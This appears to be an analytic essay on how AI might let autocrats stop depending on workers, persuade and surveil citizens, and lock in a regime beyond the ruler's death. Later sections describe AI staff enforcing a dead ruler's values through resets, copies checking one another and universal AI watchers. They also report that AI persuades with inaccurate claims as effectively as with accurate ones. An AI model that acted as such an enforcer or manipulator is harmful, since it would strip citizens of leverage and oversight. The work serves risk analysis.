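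Carvalho expects automation to reduce income tax revenue just as more people need welfare. The government would then have to tax AI companies, which would demand a say in how it spent the money. Later, that revenue could shrink too. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays taxes and hires cooks and gardeners. If it converted the factory to make robots that cooked and farmed for the family, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

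People might also lose their skills. If an AI system beats 85 percent of programmers, fewer students will learn programming, and the same system might beat 95 percent of the next generation without improving.

By the end, the elite would have no material interest in whether everyone else was healthy, educated or even alive. It would have no reason to support a universal basic income, and it could close public schools, cancel pensions and, at worst, leave most people to die.

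Carvalho writes about the United States and other democracies and leaves China to specialists, but the same calculation would apply to a dictator. Competent or not, he would not need workers if machines grew the food. This supports the view that control of labour matters more than the ruler's competence.

However, a ruler who does not need people may still keep them alive. If AI made the economy ten times larger, he could maintain everyone's present standard of living with a tenth of its output, and even a slight fear of revolt might be enough reason to do so. Carvalho doubts that such growth would happen, because output could collapse along with people's skills and incomes. But if an elite had machines that could supply everything it wanted, it could presumably build more of those machines.

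People would also have leverage until late in the process, and they could use it to demand a guaranteed income. But a ruler who promised one while he needed workers could break the promise once he no longer needed them.

A ruler who replaced workers with AI might still depend on the companies that supply it. Carvalho warns that AI companies could cut off a country's access to their systems, which would be like a national strike. If a ruler replaced ten million workers with three suppliers, he would have fewer people to fear, but any one supplier could do him more harm than a trade union could.

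### Losing leverage without a power grab

Carvalho also expects power to concentrate mostly through short-sighted steps rather than a grand design. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for states. Competing governments would adopt AI because it made their armies and offices more effective. Each step might be sensible, and services might even improve, while the government had less and less reason to listen to its citizens.

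They also argue that redistribution would reverse the dependence between state and citizen. If AI replaced most workers, a generous state could end poverty by taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income. But while someone who pays $10,000 in tax can threaten to withhold it, someone who receives $30,000 from the state has to worry that the state will withhold it. A ruler could then punish a protester by stopping one payment, without arresting anyone.

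Kulveit and colleagues also think dependence on citizens has helped some autocracies become democracies. South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers to develop, and both had democratised after about two generations. A ruler with AI workers could develop the economy without educating the people who might later demand a vote. Kotkin told Patel that very few countries have made this transition, so AI would be blocking something that was already rare.

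Politicians too could lose influence if they relied on AI to draft and interpret laws, as in the gradual takeover that Harari describes. The population would then lose its leverage without the ruler gaining it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled when machines could do half of all work, people could still withhold the other half and would have decades to organise.

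### What oil has done for rulers

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI with a "rentier state", which gets its money from a source such as oil exports and has little need to tax its citizens. No country has yet been funded by AI, but some are funded by oil. If the comparison is sound, oil should help authoritarian regimes survive.

In an early study, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil revenue let their governments keep taxes low, spend generously and pay for more security forces. Benjamin Smith reported in *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World* (2004) that regimes with more oil lasted longer and faced fewer protests.

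But countries with oil may have been less democratic even without it. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors struck oil there in 1938. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries did not generally become more authoritarian as their income from oil and minerals grew, and some results suggested the opposite.

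Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil in the 1970s. They found that oil did make a transition to democracy less likely after that. In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found that growth in a dictatorship's oil income mainly protected it from rival groups who would have set up their own dictatorship. Oil also paid for more military spending, which may have deterred coups.

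The evidence that oil helps dictators is therefore mixed, and some of the help may have come from paying the army rather than from not depending on taxpayers. Who receives the money also seems to matter. Unlike oilfields, AI companies can move abroad. Most rulers would also be buying AI from foreign suppliers, so for them it might be more like importing oil than exporting it.

In another respect, oil studies may understate what AI could do. An oil state still needs people to drive lorries, teach children and serve in the army. AI and robots could do this work as well as provide the revenue. But even a highly automated source of income needs some workers. In late 1978 a few tens of thousands of Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut production by more than half, which helped to bring down the shah. The technicians in a ruler's data centres and power stations might have the same power.

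Oil states also cast doubt on Carvalho's claim that elites who did not need workers would stop providing for them. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits. He did not need to tax his subjects, but he evidently still wanted them to stay quiet. But he relied on human soldiers and police, and a ruler with obedient machines might have felt less need to be generous.

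### How much work machines would have to do

The economy is still far from Carvalho's scenario. Wages and other payments for work make up about 60 percent of the US economy, a share that Kulveit and colleagues say has been stable for over a century. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, about 72 percent of people aged 15 to 64 had a job in 2025. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, a fifth of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI that year, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. That figure includes firms that use AI only to draft emails, so it is weak evidence of how many workers AI could replace.

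How much automation would make strikes harmless depends on whether machines can do the strikers' work. Suppose machines do 90 percent of all work, and nine in ten of the people doing the rest walk out. If each task adds to output independently, the country loses 9 percent of its production. But many tasks depend on each other, so the loss could be larger. A power station may run itself for months and then stop because nobody is there to make one repair.

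Economists can represent such bottlenecks with a formula. If machines do a share a of the work, and a share h of the human work continues during the strike, then on one common assumption about how poorly tasks replace each other, output as a fraction of its normal level is

1 / (a + (1 − a)/h).

With a at 0.9 and h at 0.1, output falls to about 53 percent of normal, so the strike cuts production by nearly half instead of by 9 percent. Machines would have to do 99 percent of the work to reduce the loss to 8 percent. Britain's output fell by about a tenth in the 2020 pandemic without bringing down its government, so a well-armed ruler could probably survive a loss of 8 or 9 percent for a while.

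On these assumptions, general strikes would lose their force between 90 and 99 percent automation. Strikes by particular groups could lose theirs much sooner. A ruler who could replace call-centre staff overnight would have no reason to fear a strike by them, even if most other work still needed people. Electricians might keep their leverage decades longer. The ruler could also keep a few trusted repair crews and let everyone else strike.

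Most employees already find it difficult to refuse to pay tax, because their employers deduct it from their wages. Refusal would also matter less to the government if people earned less. Personal income and payroll taxes supply about 84 percent of US federal revenue, so if a quarter of that money went unpaid, the government would lose about a fifth of its revenue. If labour's share of the economy fell from 60 to 10 percent, these taxes fell in proportion, and taxes on companies made up the difference, the same refusal would cost the government only 3.5 percent of its revenue. Tax resistance could therefore become harmless to the government while a strike by the remaining workers still hurt it.

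### Legitimacy or fear

A ruler who needed nobody's work might still need people to accept his rule. Kotkin argues that a regime's survival ultimately depends on legitimacy, the belief that it has the right to rule, and that technology cannot supply this belief permanently. He rejects the common idea that people in China or Russia have traded freedom for prosperity, telling Patel that "there is no bargain" because nobody can take the regime to court if it fails to deliver.

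Patel was not convinced. He pointed out that the tsar had economic growth of about 2 percent until 1917 and fell anyway, while Stalin survived by intensifying repression. He said that, historically, harsh crackdowns seem to work. Kotkin agreed that they work until the people carrying them out refuse. He added that Stalin also had legitimacy, because many people believed he was building a better world. Khrushchev revived that belief for a time, but by Gorbachev's time it was gone.

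In July 2025 Kotkin described Iran's regime as "on the precipice", with the support of perhaps a fifth of the population. But the killings of January 2026 ended the uprising against it, which fits Patel's view better. Kotkin could reply that repression had only delayed the regime's fall. But if every regime that falls must have lost its legitimacy, and every hated one that survives will fall eventually, no event could prove him wrong. His claim would be easier to test if he said how little support a regime can survive on, and for how long. Even if he is right that hated regimes with human enforcers eventually fall, a ruler may care only about the next twenty years.

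### Seeming competent

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman think that many modern dictators rely less on terror than on popularity. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), they argue that such rulers persuade the public that they are competent, while hiding much of their repression and imitating democracy. In the mathematical model in *A Theory of Informational Autocracy* (2020), only a better-informed elite can directly observe whether the ruler is competent, so an incompetent ruler has to censor its members or buy their silence.

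A simplified example shows why this can work even on sensible people. Suppose the public thinks a new ruler is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. A competent ruler has a good year 80 percent of the time and an incompetent one 40 percent of the time. After a bad year, the public lowers its estimate of the chance that the ruler is competent to 25 percent, and people revolt. An incompetent ruler therefore faces a 60 percent chance of revolt in his first year.

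If competent and incompetent rulers can both hide half of their bad years, an incompetent ruler's chance of facing a revolt falls to 30 percent. People who know about the censorship trust good news less. After hearing of a good year, they put the chance that the ruler is competent at 56 percent instead of 67 percent, but they do not revolt because that is still above 50 percent.

In this theory, competence helps a ruler stay in power mostly by leading people to believe he is competent. Good AI advice could give him more good years, and cheap automated censorship could hide more of the bad ones. AI could also reduce his need for doctors, economists and engineers, leaving him fewer well-informed people to silence.

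Censorship has limits, because people can see their own wages and the prices in shops. If a ruler hid every bad year, people would learn nothing from official news and would rely on what they saw for themselves. Some rulers then return to open force. Russia's government, one of Guriev and Treisman's main examples, has relied much more openly on prison sentences since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Whether AI can change people's minds

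Rulers have always used propaganda, but they could not send a skilled debater to argue with every citizen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than such debaters. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with either an AI system or a human.

In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included debating champions, who had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000.

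| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the groups of humans.

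AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted AI to human length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart, which would help a ruler with a poor record.

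In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. People were therefore not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, though such small increases don't show that AI could make people loyal in a crisis.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

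A ruler could repeat the conversations. Six replies of 294 words come to about 2,400 tokens, so a conversation might cost ten cents even with an expensive model. Talking to 50 million adults once a month would cost $60 million a year. But nobody has shown that repetition would sustain or increase the effect, and the ruler would have to get people to listen, whereas the study's participants volunteered and were paid.

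### Consent or pretence

A ruler could make people listen, for example by making their basic income conditional on a monthly conversation with a state chatbot. But anyone whose income depended on the conversation would have good reason to agree with whatever the chatbot told them. The ruler would see support rise but could not tell how much of it was preference falsification.

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much of a ruler's stated support is real. Half of the respondents see a list of, say, three politicians and report only how many they support. The other half see the same list with the ruler added. If the first group supports 1.2 politicians on average and the second 2.0, then about 80 percent support the ruler, although nobody has revealed their own opinion of him. Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's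 Popularity Real?* (2017). Their estimate of Putin's support was within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly, so most of it seemed genuine. A ruler with effective propaganda can evidently win real consent, at least in good times.

Nobody has published such a test of AI persuasion under a dictatorship. If people's direct answers became more favourable after months of conversation with a state chatbot but the list experiment showed no change, the chatbot would have taught them only what to say. The British results make some real persuasion plausible, particularly on subjects that people know little about. AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and by 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. A state chatbot might convince people that a foreign enemy was planning an attack, but convincing hungry people that they had enough to eat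 would be harder.

Pretended support can also protect a ruler, because people who hide their anger cannot tell how many others share it, but it is less stable than consent. If Russians had only been pretending to support Putin in 2015, one large protest might have shown them how many others were pretending, as the crowds in Leipzig showed East Germans in 1989. If a chatbot had really persuaded people to support the ruler, a protest would not reveal any such hidden opposition among them.

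A ruler who no longer needed most people's work would mainly need consent from those he still depended on, such as the technicians who maintained his machines. With so few to persuade, he could use the best models for hours on each of them. But they would also know the most about how those models worked and how the country was really doing.

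## Whether a ruler's death still ends a regime

A ruler who did not need most people's work or consent would still grow old and die. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession has been the main weakness of totalitarian rule and that technology might remove that weakness.

### Why terror eased after Stalin and Mao

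Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Caplan thinks their systems changed because new people took over, not, as is commonly believed, because the systems did not work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when reform began. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin, released most of the slave labourers and allowed some anti-Stalinist writers to publish. The colleagues who removed him stopped public discussion of the party's "mistakes" but did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 the party was running out of reliable veterans of Stalin's time, and it chose the 54-year-old Gorbachev as leader. In China, Deng Xiaoping won power after Mao died in 1976, let peasants farm largely for themselves and moved towards a market economy. China was still a dictatorship, but Caplan no longer counts it as totalitarian.

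In Caplan's account, the successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. People in freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this firsthand. To keep its future leaders loyal, a regime needs to cut off contact with the outside world, as communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind rivals that might one day overthrow it. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

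A regime could stagnate in safety if there were no free countries, so Caplan worries most about world government. He puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more at 5 percent. He raises that to 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1 percent if the number does not fall. Technology makes much less difference to his estimates. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, he puts the chance at 3 percent where parents are free to decide how to use it and 10 percent under extensive government regulation. He admits that these numbers involve guesswork, and they are of little use for estimating how long a dictator could hold a single country.

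The historical evidence is also limited. Caplan treats the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation, and North Korea fits his theory only in part. Power there passed from father to son in 1994 and again in 2011, and neither heir relaxed the regime's control much, even though South Korea is rich, free and shares the same language. North Korea fell far behind the South, as Caplan would expect, but its nuclear weapons make it dangerous to attack.

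### Finding the sceptics in the party

Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet leaders kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real danger to the regime came from "closet sceptics" inside the party, and he suggests that brain scans or genetic tests might one day expose them. An AI system that inferred officials' loyalties from their conversations, as Amodei fears, could also expose these sceptics.

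Screening a few candidates for the leadership would avoid much of the base-rate problem, because sceptics might be fairly common among them. Suppose that four of 20 candidates are secret sceptics, and that a test correctly identifies 90 percent of sceptics and 90 percent of loyal candidates. A party that chose at random would pick a sceptic 20 percent of the time. If it chose only from those who passed the test, that figure would fall to less than 3 percent. Over five successions, its chance of picking at least one sceptic would fall from 67 percent to about 13 percent. The test would also reject one or two loyal candidates each time, but about 14 would remain.

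But Gorbachev might have passed such a test, because he never meant to end the party's rule. A party that wanted to keep out people like him would have to test candidates' judgement as well as their loyalty.

### What happens when a dictator dies

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and found in *When Dictators Die* that these deaths seldom led to a change of regime. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still in place a year later in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent when leaders left office through coups, civil wars or other means.

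The gap between those two figures exaggerates how harmless a ruler's death is, because coups and civil wars tend to strike regimes that are already in trouble. Rulers who died in office had also been in power for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways, according to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, so they had had more time to build a regime that could survive them. Comparing the year after a death with an ordinary year would be more informative. If a regime of this kind normally had a 5 percent chance of falling each year, the 13 percent that fell would mean that a death more than doubled the risk.

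One year can also be too short to show whether a ruler's death ended a regime. Francisco Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections about nineteen months later.

More recent research points to the same conclusion. In *A very grim portrait* (2023), one of the researchers told Meduza that after 20 years in office, personalist rulers, who concentrate power in their own hands, leave mainly by dying. Their deaths are more destabilising than those of other autocrats, but the regime still survives about 80 percent of the time.

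Caplan's claim is about what the successors do, so none of this refutes it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) define a regime as continuing if the same leadership group stays in control and follows the same basic rules. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, for example, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the regime continued. By that definition, the Soviet regime survived Stalin's death and the Chinese regime survived Mao's, although millions of people's lives changed completely.

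Nobody seems to have counted how often a dead ruler's main policies survive him. The closest evidence is Jones and Olken's finding that economic growth often changes markedly after an autocrat dies, which suggests that policy often does too. A ruler who mainly wants his party to stay in power already has a good chance of that. Technology would offer more to a ruler who wants to go on ruling, or who wants his own aims to prevail after he dies.

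### Keeping the ruler alive

In September 2025 an open microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both aged 72, talking about living longer. Reuters reported that Putin's interpreter said repeated organ transplants might make people younger and even immortal. Xi replied that some people expected humans to live to 150 this century.

Medicine is still far from the life extension discussed in that conversation. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years. Rapamycin, a drug given to transplant patients, lengthens the lives of mice, but no trial has shown that any drug slows ageing as a whole in people. Surgeons can replace a failing kidney or heart, but not a brain. Even a large medical advance might extend a ruler's life by less than he hopes. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so a treatment that halved the risk at every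 age would give a man of 72 about the same risk as a man of 64 has today, and add at most about eight years to his life.

Supporters of the enhancement view might reply that medicine, perhaps with the help of AI, could eventually stop ageing. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, Caplan has given an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had been able to live on. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed on the same podcast in 2018. He had used data on authoritarian leaders to estimate how age affects their risk of losing power. According to an extract from the interview in *Against immortality?*, he found that removing the effect of ageing added only four years to the average leader's roughly 12 in power. Most dictators lose power to the people around them long before old age threatens their rule.

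The two estimates imply very different annual risks of losing power. Stalin died 65 years before 2018, so an 80 percent chance of still being in power in 2018 implies a risk of about a third of one percent a year. A ruler who lasts 16 years on average faces a risk of about 6 percent a year, and would have less than a 2 percent chance of lasting 65 years. Stalin was safer than the average ruler because he had already got rid of his rivals, and Sandberg agrees that the risk tends to fall after the first few years. But even at 2 percent a year, Stalin's chance of lasting 65 more years would have been only about 27 percent.

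However, a few rulers can last much longer than the average. One participant in the discussion of the forum post found Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring, because the danger lies with dictators who hold power for a very long time. If every unageing ruler faced the same 6 percent annual risk of losing power, fewer than two in a thousand would last a century. If instead nine in ten faced a 15 percent annual risk and the tenth faced only 1 percent, the average time in power would still be 16 years, but nearly four rulers in a hundred would last a century.

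Longer life could also make a ruler's position more dangerous. A minister who expects to inherit power in five years has a reason to wait, but he loses it if he expects the ruler to live another century. The ruler would also need to stay mentally sharp, and nothing would prevent him from changing his policies. Of the possible ways to keep a ruler's death from ending the regime, extending his life depends most on his competence, because he would have to keep outwitting ambitious subordinates for as long as he lived.

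### A ruler who exists as software

An emulated ruler would not age, and backups could protect him from accidents and assassins. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues that emulated people, whom he calls "digital people", could make lock-in possible. Under lock-in, a regime or its values become extremely hard to change for a very long time.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the whole population, not just the ruler, exists as software in a virtual world. Whoever controls that world could program it to undo any change of leadership. If a general seized the palace, for example, the program would reset everything, including his memory, to the day before. An uploaded ruler could not do this to people with bodies.

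This would require human brain emulation and trustworthy engineers, and people would also have to move into a world that the ruler controlled. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it.

### Aims that outlive the ruler

A ruler could also accept that he will die, and leave AI staff to pursue his aims after his death. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed account of how that might work. They assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that with AGI an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, but they don't claim that this is likely.

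The institution would first have to store the values. A written law does this poorly because it doesn't settle cases its author never considered. If a dead ruler had banned private farming, for example, it would be unclear whether the ban covered a family whose robot grows tomatoes on the roof. Finnveden and his co-authors propose storing a mind that can answer such questions, either an emulation of a person or an AI system that has discussed many difficult cases with the institution's founders. Officials could start it up whenever a new question arose.

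Next, the institution would have to protect the stored mind from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies of the data and use the majority value for each digit. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies in many places and replace any it lost.

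Error correction cannot prevent changes that come from learning. An AI tax official has to learn new facts to do its job, and after ten years its aims might have shifted. The institution could therefore reset its AI staff often and have less experienced copies check the work of more experienced ones. For an important decision, it could brief several fresh copies of the original mind differently and compare their answers. If they disagreed, it could choose an imperfect but safe option. At the extreme, it could ban any research, including philosophy, that might lead its AI systems to question their aims.

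Finally, the AI staff would have to enforce the values against everyone else. They would run the army, the power stations and the factories, so nobody could stop the institution by going on strike. They would also watch for people building powerful weapons or a rival organisation.

Finnveden and his co-authors consider giving every person a full-time AI watcher. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times the output of the world economy. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce this to $7 trillion. They cite estimates that computing has become between six and 300 times cheaper per decade, so such a fall could take from eight to 26 years. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

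They are fairly confident that values could be stored and the institution defended, but less confident that AI could be given the right aims and keep them. They argue that human-level AI would be enough, and that an institution without competitors could use slow, expensive checks. But if engineers cannot make AI obey a living ruler, it will not carry out that ruler's wishes after death either.

If AI staff can run a regime on a ruler's instructions, the ruler need not be competent, or even alive. The staff would supply the intelligence, and he would only have to state his aims. But a foolish ruler could still do lasting damage by stating them badly. For example, if Mao had left instructions to keep the village steel furnaces of the Great Leap Forward burning, capable AI staff might have done so through one famine after another, whereas the same staff instructed to make China strong might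 soon have abandoned the furnaces.

### Why the dead might not be obeyed

The living have often ignored a dead ruler's wishes. In the winter of 1922–23 the ailing Lenin dictated notes urging the party to remove Stalin as its general secretary. After Lenin died, the party's leaders kept Stalin in his post and did not publish the notes. They could just as easily have ignored an AI adviser that spoke for Lenin. To prevent this, a ruler would have to put AI in control of his army before he died, and trust it with his own life. His engineers would also have strong reason to change the aims he had given the AI as soon as he died.

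People also disagree about what a dead ruler meant. In 1977 supporters of Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, pledged to uphold all of Mao's decisions and follow all of his instructions. Deng's allies replied with a slogan Mao had used, "seek truth from facts", and Deng won. A stored copy of the ruler's mind could settle such arguments if everyone accepted it as the right version. In the mid-1920s Stalin defended a policy that let peasants farm and trade privately, and by the end of the decade he was destroying it. An AI system trained on the earlier Stalin might have judged the later one a traitor. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that one central source could interpret the values for the whole institution, but whoever chose that source would have enormous power.

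They worry less about outside shocks. They cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation this century, and they expect AI to survive disasters better than people because it could run on nuclear power if dust blocked out the sun. They are less certain about computer attacks, which might do more damage if one institution controlled everything.

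Foreign rivals are a much more serious obstacle for the ruler of a single country. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, which no dictator has today. Without that dominance, the ruler's AI staff would face a version of Caplan's dilemma. If they refused new ideas and new kinds of AI to protect the ruler's aims, the country would fall behind others that accepted them, but if they accepted them to keep up, the staff's aims might drift.

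A dictator might not care whether his regime lasts a million years. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an institution could first secure itself for a few decades and extend that later. Stalin's system of mass terror and slave labour began to soften within months of his death because his successors wanted it to. AI staff that kept to his aims could have maintained it for as long as they held off the country's enemies.
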